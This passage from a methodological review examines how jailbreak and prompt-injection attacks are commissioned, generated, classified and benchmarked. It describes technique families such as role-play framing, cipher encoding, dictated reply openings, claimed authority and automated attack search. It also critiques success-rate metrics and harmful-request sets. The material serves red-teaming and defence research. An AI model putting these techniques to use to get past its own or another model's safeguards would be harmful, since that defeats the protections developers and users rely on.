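Schulhoff and colleagues contrast their contest, HackAPrompt, with Anthropic's 2022 collection, in which hired workers attacked a model directly, with no application instructions to override. Anthropic's dialogues are therefore closer to jailbreaks, and HackAPrompt's entries are closer to prompt injections, though people often list both as "red-team data".

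Paying people for their time has some advantages over paying for results. The client can assign subjects, keep failed attacks, and ask testers what they were trying to do, which forum posts and leaderboards rarely record. The attacks will still reflect the client's instructions and the people it hired. If every tester gets the same list of worrying topics, the collection will cover little outside that list.

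By 2025, developers and government institutes were also commissioning attacks through competitions. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page lists the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the $171,800 in prizes. Anthropic proposed the contest on hidden instructions, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, commented on the scoring. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models, and the two institutes received all the attacks.

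Sponsors can thus buy attacks on whatever concerns them at the time. Gray Swan lists other Arena contests that offered $60,000 for attacks using images and $20,000 for making models reveal dangerous reasoning behind a harmless final answer. The contest on hidden instructions now runs regularly, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a new version of the Arena had $300,000 in prizes.

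The terms of a commission also determine which safeguards the attacks have to beat. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off the filters that some run by default, so that they could test the models alone. Their collection may therefore include many attacks that a product's filters would have stopped, and it will lack attacks designed to evade them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bug bounty that comes closer to ordinary use, because it targets agents together with the software that surrounds them in real products. Gray Swan is running the bounty, and Reflection, the company behind Beam, is a co-sponsor.

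Government institutes have recruited the general public as well as specialists like those behind some of the cipher-based jailbreaks in the last section. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an online exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in late 2024. It was open to all US residents, and participants tried to produce as many rule-breaking responses as they could from three models. A later exercise in Singapore looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Recruiting speakers of particular languages is a practical way to find attacks that forum searches miss because they rely on English tags.

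### Software that writes attacks

Programs can now do much of this work. Some generate many random variations of a prompt and keep those that succeed, and developers have begun to train models specifically as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, learned through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself or a partner. OpenAI built it because existing ways of finding weaknesses could not keep up with its models, and because those models did so well on the usual robustness tests that the tests were no longer informative.

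Software that generates attacks often starts from human work. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks from LLMail-Inject's second phase into 12 families, then write 500 new prompts from descriptions of these families, so the prompts came from techniques that contestants had already found. Of the 500, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not let the program revise failed prompts, and a version that could do so would probably succeed more often.

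Attacks generated by software are easier to label than those written by people, because a program can log every attempt, setting and response. However, the program's measure of success can bias the collection. If the program searches for prompts that a judge scores as successful, it may find prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes, and the collection will then contain "successes" that never drew a harmful answer.

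Most testers do not write such software from scratch. They use libraries that package known attacks, and four of the best known contain quite different things:

| Library | Maintained by | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Probes that send known types of attack, and detectors that check the responses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Tools that rewrite prompts, procedures for longer conversations, and scorers |
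| HarmBench | Academic researchers and the Center for AI Safety | Base requests, code for attack methods, and a classifier that judges responses |
| promptfoo's database | Promptfoo, which also makes a testing tool | Written descriptions of published attacks and weaknesses |

A tester can run the first three directly. An entry in promptfoo's database only records that an attack exists, so someone still has to implement it. A claim to have tested every attack in a library therefore means little without the library's name, its version and the settings.

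The number of attacks in a library is also a poor guide to how well it finds weaknesses, because a service with hundreds of chatbot prompts may have few that suit an agent handling bank transfers. *GreyZone* (2026) instead compares the success, coverage and cost of four automated services, including PyRIT and Promptfoo, on 46 scenarios built around existing agent applications. It checks records of what the agent did to confirm that an attack broke the rule in question.

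### Rebuilding attacks from published papers

Libraries lag behind research because someone has to turn each new paper into working code. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, gave this job to AI agents and checked whether the rebuilt attacks succeeded as often as the originals. Their system works in stages:

1. A planning model reads the paper, along with the authors' code if there is any, and writes a detailed specification.
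2. A coding model turns the specification into a program.
3. An auditing model compares the program with the specification line by line and sends back any faults for correction, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system runs the attack with the paper's test requests, target model and judge, as far as it can match them, and subtracts the published ASR from the new one.
5. If the new rate is more than ten points too low, another agent gets one chance to repair the program. The system keeps the repaired version unless it does worse.

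Writing a program took 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the mean gap between the rebuilt and published rates was +0.26 percentage points, which Fang and colleagues present as evidence of high fidelity. But positive and negative gaps cancel out in a mean, so two rebuilds that missed by 20 points in opposite directions would have a mean gap of zero.

The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each miss, was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. (Three of the published gaps do not match the rates printed beside them. Correcting them raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9 and leaves the mean gap at +0.26.) Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed by more than ten. That is a respectable result for automatic work, but the near-zero mean gap makes it look more exact than it is.

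The repair rule also pushes the results upward, because it gave a second chance only to attacks that did too badly. Repairs cut the average shortfall of the six attacks that qualified from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would have been roughly −1.5 to −1.8 points.

A reimplemented attack also fails as a reproduction if it scores much higher than the original. The largest gap, +20 points, is for an attack that hides key words and has the model fill them in. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase to better handling of retries and a more consistent choice of which word to hide. Those changes may improve the attack, but they make the new version unsuitable for checking the original paper's claim.

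The choice of papers also limits the finding. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on JailbreakBench or AdvBench, another widely used set of base requests, and only text attacks that do not need full access to the target's internals. The 30 attacks come from 26 papers because they include four pairs of variants. Half of the attacks had published success rates above 90%, so a rebuilt version could not exceed the published rate by much, and almost any strong attack would come close to it.

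Fang and colleagues recognise that matching a success rate near 100% proves little. They also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand, scoring features such as the order of steps, the wording of prompts and the rule for stopping. All four passed, with scores of 12 to 16 out of 16. This comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers only four attacks, all of which had public code.

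Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. Adding the code raised the average ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%. The gain was about five points for two simple attacks and 48.6 points for a complicated one that uses scenarios from game theory. However, they chose the five partly because their rebuilt versions had beaten the published rates, so the average gain is probably larger than usual. The original papers reported an average of 77.0%, which is 9.3 points below the versions built with code and 10.5 points above those built without it.

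The full set of 30 gives a less selective comparison:

| Material available | Attacks | Mean gap from published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and authors' code | 22 | +2.0 points |
| Paper only | 8 | −4.5 points |

The difference is in the same direction but much smaller. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the two groups contain different attacks and some of the papers without code had used human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o.

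The AI system used to rebuild an attack can matter more than any of this. When Fang and colleagues used a different planning model, the success rate of the game-theory attack fell from 100% to 46%, while that of a simpler word-puzzle attack rose slightly. Someone who saw only the 46% might conclude that the method was weak or that the target had become safer. A catalogue that includes rebuilt attacks should therefore give the published rate beside the new one and record the materials and models used to rebuild each attack.

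## Sorting attacks by technique

Once a compiler has gathered attacks, the catalogue needs technique labels so that its users can find what they want and see what is missing. The compiler must first decide what to sort by. Take the bedtime-story attack on Larkspur 2, the invented model that must not reveal who stole the teapot. Five common ways of sorting give it five different labels:

| Sort by | Label |
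|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Fictional framing |
| How someone found the prompt | Written by hand |
| Why it works | Following instructions conflicts with the developer's rule |
| The attacker's access | Black-box: the attacker can send messages and read replies, but cannot see inside the model |
| Harm sought | Disclosure of protected information |

All five labels are correct, and they suit different users. Someone building a filter needs to know about the wording, while someone deciding which subjects a model should refuse needs to know about the harm. Mixing several ways of sorting in one list causes problems because an attack can then belong in two places. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), for example, has one class for short trigger phrases, including those found by software, and another for attacks that rely mainly on triggers found by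 software.

### Sorting by why an attack works

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of jailbreaks and names the two weaknesses in safety training that NIST also describes. "Competing objectives" refers to the conflict between safety and a model's other aims, and "mismatched generalisation" to gaps in what safety training covers, such as requests in cipher.

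Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, comparing attacks with altered versions. An attack that dictated the opening words of the reply worked on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. Instructions that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal worked on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed the instructions. Writing the requests in Base64, a standard data encoding, worked on 34%, but on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually failed to decode them. This is consistent with the attack depending on the model's ability to read Base64.

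The samples are small (22% against 6% is seven successes against two), but the comparisons show that the details of the instructions matter, though they are weaker evidence about the cause. Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies keep the details of these models private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still started from the same two categories. Such a label is therefore a guess about the model, and a coder cannot determine it from the prompt alone.

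Two categories are also too few for finding gaps in a collection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, use a finer scheme for prompt injections called PIATLAS. It has six classes, one for each judgement a model has to make about a piece of text:

- what the text says
- who it comes from
- whether it is an instruction, and with what authority
- whether there are good reasons to comply
- whether the request suits the situation
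- what form the reply should take

Each injection is classified by the judgement it interferes with. The version of this classification in *AutoPI* divides the six classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis present the sequence of judgements as a simplification rather than the order in which a model works, but they cite studies of model internals that support parts of it. One of these studies found that models represent injected text written in the user's style as if the user had written it, even when it is marked as tool output.

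### Sorting by what the attacker does

Other schemes describe the attacker's actions and leave the cause open. Inie and colleagues, who interviewed people about how they attack models, sorted the answers into five categories, 12 strategies and 35 techniques:

| Category | Strategies | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | Changes the form of the text, for instance by using code, special markers or a different tone |
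| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Uses methods that might sway a person, or asks innocent-sounding questions that bring out bias |
| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | Describes an imaginary computer or setting where different rules apply |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres; re-storying; role-playing | Borrows a familiar kind of text or character, or redirects a story already under way |
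| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Tries again under different conditions, or asks the model itself for help |

The total of 35 counts one technique twice, because it appears under two strategies. The techniques also differ greatly in breadth. Two encodings each count as a technique, while "scenarios" covers almost any invented situation. A collection that covers 30 of the 35 could therefore be broad or have large gaps.

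A compiler cannot identify some of these techniques from the text of a prompt alone. The scattershot strategy, for example, consists of asking for another response, starting a new conversation or raising the temperature. Inie and colleagues also observe that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies, which is a reason to record both.

Giarrusso and colleagues built their scheme from earlier taxonomies and from 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They labelled the conversations by hand, usually with more than one technique each. The table gives the share of conversations in which each family appeared and how often the attacks in those conversations succeeded.

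| Family | What the attacker does | Share of conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as a story, game or research | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that pull against the safety rules | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long, complex or fragmented task | 21.2% | 13.1% |
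| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, insists or threatens | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Builds up misleading or increasingly harmful context | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority, or says the model's limits are off | 7.3% | 11.0% |

"Data poisoning" here means manipulating the conversation, but security specialists normally use the term for tampering with a model's training data, so anyone merging catalogues could confuse the two.

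Fang and colleagues keep the way an attack searches for a prompt separate from the way it packages the request. They gave each of the 30 attacks they rebuilt from published papers one label for each. There are four kinds of search:

- Single-pass attacks build one prompt and send it.
- Sampling attacks produce random variants and keep one that works.
- Stateful attacks change their approach between attempts, using a stored history or a set of strategies, but ignore the target's replies.
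- Victim-in-the-loop attacks revise the prompt in the light of those replies.

The paper also describes five kinds of packaging, which it calls carriers. Reframing rewords the request, for instance by changing its tense. A contextual wrapper puts the request inside a story, role or document, and a formal wrapper expresses it as code, an equation or a structured form. Obfuscation hides the request so that the model has to reconstruct it. A multi-strategy carrier chooses among several kinds of packaging or combines them.

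Security teams often use broader schemes. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten main risks of applications built on language models, and Damianakis and Psounis note that prompt injection has come first since the first edition in 2023. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US nonprofit MITRE, sorts techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage of an operation, and lists jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. NIST's taxonomy, as Inie and colleagues describe it, sorts by the stage of machine learning under attack and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These schemes let a company report an attack in terms that other security teams recognise, but their main headings do little to distinguish one jailbreak from another.

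### One attack under three schemes

Suppose a tester sends Larkspur 2 a single message with three parts. It gives the model a fictional role, puts the question about the teapot in a cipher, and dictates how the reply must begin. Coding each part separately gives these labels:

| Part of the attack | Wei and colleagues | Inie and colleagues | Fang and colleagues (packaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional role | Competing objectives | Role-playing | Contextual wrapper |
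| Question in cipher | Mismatched generalisation | Code and encoding | Obfuscation |
| Dictated opening | Competing objectives | No clear match | No clear match |

The cause-based scheme groups the role with the dictated opening, although they look very different. The other two schemes separate the role from the cipher but have no obvious place for the dictated opening, though Giarrusso and colleagues would list it under goal conflict. The attack is single-pass on the search axis.

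A coder who may choose only one kind of packaging has a harder decision. "Multi-strategy" seems to fit, but Fang and colleagues describe that class as one where choosing and combining disguises is the core of the method, and this message is fixed. The boundary is uncertain even in their own labels. They class EquaCode as a formal wrapper, although the paper's title calls it a "multi-strategy" approach. Their choice is defensible because EquaCode combines equations with code, but someone searching the catalogue for multi-strategy attacks would miss it.

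If the coder labels this attack only as "contextual wrapper", a developer looking for attacks that use ciphers will not find it. The Italian data contains 2,296 labels from the seven families, spread over at most 1,254 conversations that used any technique. Allowing only one family per conversation would have discarded at least 45% of those labels.

A single label also hides the contribution of the other techniques in a combined attack. On Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues found that telling the model how to begin its reply never worked, ruling out refusals worked on 16% of requests, and encoding the request in Base64 worked on 38%. An attack that combined all three worked on 66%. If a catalogue listed that attack under "encoding", readers would overestimate how well encoding works on its own.

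Converting labels from one scheme to another is also risky. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* lists claiming to do research as an example of competing objectives. Giarrusso and colleagues say that their goal-conflict family corresponds to competing objectives, but they put the research claim under impersonation and fiction. Converting labels by that correspondence would misfile every such prompt, so it is safer to keep the original text and label it again.

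### Do coders agree on the labels?

Counts by technique mean little if two coders would label the same attack differently. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) made one of the more detailed checks of this, though they classified requests by the harm sought rather than by technique. They had six small open models sort each base request into one of 14 kinds of cyber-attack, such as phishing and password cracking, and kept the majority label. Two experts then labelled a sample of 300 prompts. At least five models had agreed on half of these prompts, and only three on the other half.

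| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 72.6% |
| Models' majority label with the first expert | 54.2% |
| Models' majority label with the second expert | 64.8% |
| Models' majority label with both experts, where the experts agreed | 71.1% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that unanimous agreement among the six models is a reliable proxy for expert judgement. The 71.1% figure does not support this, because it covers prompts on which the experts agreed. Testing the conclusion would require measuring how often the models' label matched the experts' when all six models agreed.

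The models' label differed from the experts' on 29% of the prompts on which the two experts agreed, and those prompts were probably the easier ones. Both experts and the models gave the same label for only about 52% of the whole sample (0.726 × 0.711). The experts also agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the models, so replacing an expert with the models' vote would have made the labels less consistent.

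The sample may also contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. The researchers wrote 912 variants of each of 125 base requests, and each variant inherited the label of its original. Five of the six models put almost exactly 912 prompts in the category for backdoors (hidden ways into a system), so that category consists almost entirely of one request and its variants. The experts' 95.0% agreement on backdoors requires at least 20 prompts, so they were probably judging the same request repeatedly.

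In the study's category for attacks using USB devices, the experts agreed with each other 97.2% of the time, but the models' label never matched theirs. No model had put more than two base requests in that category, so one or two mistakes may account for the whole mismatch.

The study also reports an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.053 for the six models, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. This kappa is misleading because Hossain and colleagues reduced each label to whether it matched the majority's. If exactly five of the six models matched the majority on every prompt, 67% of the pairs of judgements would agree, but chance agreement would be calculated as 72%, so kappa would be −0.2 despite the broad agreement.

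There is less evidence on labels for technique. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in 91 successful conversations and compared its answers with their own labels. Its recall, the share of the human labels that it found, was 0.22 for the seven families. Including the taxonomy in the prompt raised this only to 0.26. Recall may have been low partly because GPT-5 was asked for techniques likely to make the target model comply in its next reply, while the human labels covered the techniques in the conversation generally.

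How well a labelling method works probably also depends on the kind of text. *AutoPI* writes each injection from the description of one sub-technique, which should make it easier to label than a conversation in which a student tries several things at once. Someone compiling a catalogue therefore cannot assume that a method will work as well on new material. It is worth having two people independently label a sample of the catalogue itself and publishing their agreement for each class.

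### Finding gaps, and reading too much into counts

A taxonomy is most useful for showing what a collection leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis explain why omissions matter with a simple inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker who is restricted to class c. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that a test includes, then:

lowest R_c in S ≥ lowest R_c in C

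Suppose a model, Larkspur 2, withstands 90% of role-playing attacks, 85% of persuasion attacks and 40% of cipher attacks. If a test includes no ciphers, the model's lowest score will be 85% instead of 40%. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the benchmarks researchers usually use to test defences for agents contain only two to four of the six PIATLAS classes.

Letting an attacker adapt does not necessarily make up for techniques missing from a collection. In one test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the figure fell to 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

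They therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of classes or techniques that produced at least one success, beside the attack success rate. The two measures can rank searches differently. In results they cite from another tool, ASPIRE, a search that concentrated on attacks already known to work succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new approaches succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

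A tool can get a higher coverage score if it generates its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score it. *AutoPI* covered over 90% of PIATLAS techniques against one open model, while none of the rival tools exceeded 65%. But *AutoPI* is designed to work through the PIATLAS list, and the rivals are not. A fairer comparison would also score all the tools on a taxonomy that none of them had used to generate attacks. Even then, the scores would not account for techniques missing from that taxonomy.

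Using two axes makes some gaps easy to see. Counting the labels that Fang and colleagues gave their 30 attacks produces this grid:

| Search | Reframing | Contextual | Formal | Obfuscation | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Sampling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stateful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim-in-the-loop | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the 20 combinations are empty. The researchers included only papers that used particular test sets, so a combination may be empty only because nobody had tried it on those sets. Someone compiling a collection can still use the empty combinations to decide where to look next.

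The same counts cannot show how common a technique is outside the collection. Impersonation appeared in half of the Italian conversations because 48 students on one course chose it for their tasks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a separate paper, which proposed PIATLAS and found that people attacking a live defence used obfuscation, social engineering and faked structure far more often than one would expect from curated collections.

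Success rates do not show how dangerous a technique is. In the Italian data, data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2%, but that was 34 successes in 198 conversations, and impersonation was only about two percentage points behind. The tasks also differed in difficulty. One task, breaking an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%, so any family that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

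A class's average success rate can also depend on one or two attacks. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on GPT-5.1, sampling attacks averaged 50.9% and victim-in-the-loop attacks 26.8%. On GPT-4, the victim-in-the-loop attacks did better. They suggest that the best kind of search depends on the target. But only five attacks used sampling, and two of those were variants of the same method, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 23.5%, below the victim-in-the-loop average.

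## Choosing the harmful requests that attacks are tested on

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over base requests, so it depends on those requests as well as on the attack. If a model has no reason to refuse some of them, the score will include successes that the attack did not cause. If ten of them ask for much the same thing, that subject counts ten times. Many researchers take their requests from a few public sets, so a fault in one set can affect dozens of studies.

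### The standard sets

| Set | Requests | Contents | Main known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | Blunt instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, fraud and violence | Near-repeats, and items that some developers might allow |
| HarmBench (2024) | Over 400 | Subjects including cybercrime, chemical and biological threats, copyright and harassment | Papers use different subsets |
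| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | Ten categories of misuse, with a harmless request on a similar topic for each harmful one | Small size |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | Questions based on rules that several developers share | Short single messages in English, like most such sets |

AdvBench began with 500 instructions and grew to 520, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). Language models wrote some of them, and *TwinBreak* (2025) notes that some are very similar to each other. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) objects to AdvBench's questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. StrongREJECT tried to avoid such problems by first collecting the rules that developers had in common and then gathering questions.

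Readers cannot tell from a set's name which requests a study used. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) gives HarmBench's size as over 400 requests, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues give it as 321 in *HELM Safety*, and *TwinBreak* gives it as 200. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) uses an official subset of 80. Beyer and colleagues found studies that tested on as few as 40 requests, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen them.

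Small sets also give imprecise results. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. With 25 successes out of 50, the same method gives roughly 36% to 64%. Both intervals assume that the requests are a random sample of the ones the tester cares about, which is rarely true.

### Who still uses them

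Academic researchers still rely heavily on these sets. Because many of AdvBench's requests are repetitive, researchers cut it to a subset of 50, which *For Research Purpose Only* called the most common benchmark in work on black-box jailbreaks in November 2026. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses this subset for most of its experiments. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, uses JailbreakBench's 100 requests and assumes the model should refuse all of them, without trying to define what counts as harmful.

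Old sets let researchers compare new results with earlier ones, but a set's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models. Papers with prominent authors, or with code that ran without changes, were cited more, but papers with better-written code were not. Faults may also go uncorrected for years. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and classed 137 of their GitHub repositories as stale.

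Companies releasing leading models have used public sets much less. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and checked which ones developers had used for 29 leading model releases, as of July 2024. Only 14 had been used, six of them for a single release. None of the four sets above was among the five most popular. Developers reported no safety results for 13 of the releases, and for 11 of the other 16 they relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

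Little had changed by the time of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its table of nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks for seven leading models is mostly empty. Only GPT-5.2 has a reported StrongREJECT result, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has reported results on more than two of the nine benchmarks. Developers do test their models, but mostly with their own material. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. Those in industry described relying on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to generalise from, but they are consistent with the evidence from model releases.

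### Requests that are not really harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, argue that many reported success rates are invalid because of the requests used to measure them. They treat a set of base requests as a sample of all the requests that would make a model break a particular rule if it complied. If complying with a request would break no rule, the request does not belong in the sample, and an answer to it is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

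One set of 160 requests was released with a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. It has ten requests for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. In the comparison's own tests with no attack, the recorded success rate ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories. One of the requests classed as harmful asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

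Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten requests on political activity with OpenAI's policy, which forbade campaigning, lobbying and producing campaign material aimed at particular groups. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the ten asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write scripts for campaign calls, and gave no details of the campaign. A model can truthfully answer yes without writing any scripts.

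In the sample responses published with the set, Llama 3 refused only the request that clearly broke the policy. Counting every other response as a success would give an attack success rate of 90%, although several of those responses were generic advice or requests for more information. The compilers had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, at over 80%, even though OpenAI explicitly banned it. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

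They also question comparisons between categories. Nobody has matched the requests for difficulty, so a set may combine an easy test on adult content with a hard one on hate speech. A higher ASR in one category may reflect only the wording of its requests. The comparison would make sense if each category contained a representative sample of what real users ask, because the rates would then measure how often the model fails in practice.

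### How harmless requests distort a score

Suppose a set has 100 requests, 30 of them harmless. The model always answers the harmless ones and, without an attack, refuses the other 70. Attack A gets answers to 20% of the harmful requests (14), and attack B gets answers to 40%. The last row shows attack A against a defence that blocks only the harmless requests.

| Test | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered | Reported ASR | ASR on harmful requests |
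|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30% | 0% |
| Attack A | 30 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 44% | 20% |
| Attack B | 30 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 58% | 40% |
| Attack A, with the defence | 0 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 14% | 20% |

In general, if a share *h* of the requests is harmless and always answered, and the attack succeeds on a share *a* of the rest:

reported ASR = h + (1 − h) × a

For attack A this is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44. Subtracting the no-attack rate of 0.30 leaves 14 percentage points, which understates the attack's 20% success rate because the 14 successes came from 70 requests, not 100.

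Attacks tested on the same requests may still be ranked correctly, as they are in this example, but attack B looks only about a third better than A when it is really twice as good. Rankings of defences are less reliable. The defence in the last row seems to cut the ASR from 44% to 14%, yet it doesn't prevent a single harmful answer. A set like this gives better scores to models and filters that refuse requests they should allow.

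### Checking a set before using it

The remedy starts with writing down the rule the test is about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 66% of the 210 benchmarks it surveyed did not explicitly specify the risks they covered. The record should include the rule's date or version. OpenAI has changed its usage policy several times since the 160 requests came out, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to work from the version that was probably in force at the time.

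The choice of rule depends on the purpose of the test. A company testing its own product can use its own policy. For comparisons between developers, Beyer and colleagues recommend including only content that most or all of them consider harmful, so that no model loses points for answering something its developer chose to allow. But such a set doesn't test rules that only one developer has, even if they are important for its product.

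The next step is to compare each request with the rule. Larkspur 2's rule against giving away the endings of detective novels shows the kinds of decision involved:

| Candidate request | Would an answer break the rule? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who stole the teapot in *The Missing Teapot*? | Yes | Keep it |
| Are you able to reveal the endings of novels? | No, "yes" reveals nothing | Rewrite it as a direct request |
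| Does the gardener have an alibi? | Perhaps, depending on how much a clue gives away | Make the rule more precise, or drop the request |
| Who wrote *The Missing Teapot*? | No | Move it to the harmless controls |

At least two people should do this independently, because they will disagree about the third kind of request. Moderation software is a poor substitute because the set it selects will change when the software is updated. *OTTER* (2026) ran all 520 AdvBench requests through OpenAI's moderation tool and kept the 457 that it flagged, but earlier versions of the tool had flagged far fewer.

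#### Running the requests without an attack

Testers should then send every request unchanged, with the same settings and judge that they will use for the attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did this with AdvBench's 50-request subset. They judged the responses in three ways:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 0% | 30% | 8% |
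| Trained classifier | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria | 0% | 24% | 0% |

The no-attack rate therefore depends on the requests, the model and the judge, so a tester can't use a rate from another study. It also affects how to interpret attack results. Under the third judge, an attack that adds machine-optimised text to the request scored 34% on Vicuna, only ten percentage points above the no-attack rate. Translating the requests into less widely used languages scored 6%, well below the no-attack rate.

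A model that answers many of the requests without an attack may be unsafe, so a high no-attack rate doesn't prove that the requests are harmless. Llama 2 refused all 50 of these requests, so Vicuna's answers probably have more to do with Vicuna than with AdvBench. A request that even cautious models answer is more likely to be harmless and is worth rereading. Deleting every request that the target answers without an attack would remove some of its most serious failures and leave each model with a different test.

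The largest recent paired test of this kind is in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The researchers sent eight models 264 base requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, with and without attacks. They judged both sets of responses by a written standard from MLCommons' separate safety benchmark. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The researchers chose the requests partly by how various models responded to them, so the 11.08% figure doesn't estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use.

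Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised requests, and refusals triggered by a prompt's resemblance to a jailbreak rather than by its subject. The ASR alone would not have shown this decrease, because a model can become safer under attack and still have an ASR above zero.

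#### Adding harmless look-alikes

A model that refuses requests only because they look dangerous will also refuse some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. To detect this, testers add requests that resemble harmful ones but break no rule, and report how often the model refuses them. XSTest, a widely used set of such requests, includes a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless counterparts to its harmful requests.

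These controls need the same checking as the harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues criticise one larger set for including a question about writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse that, so a refusal is not clearly a mistake. Beyer and colleagues prefer unambiguous items, and suggest extending XSTest or using the 1,306 similar prompts in CoCoNot, a newer set. Large control sets are practical because each prompt needs only one response.

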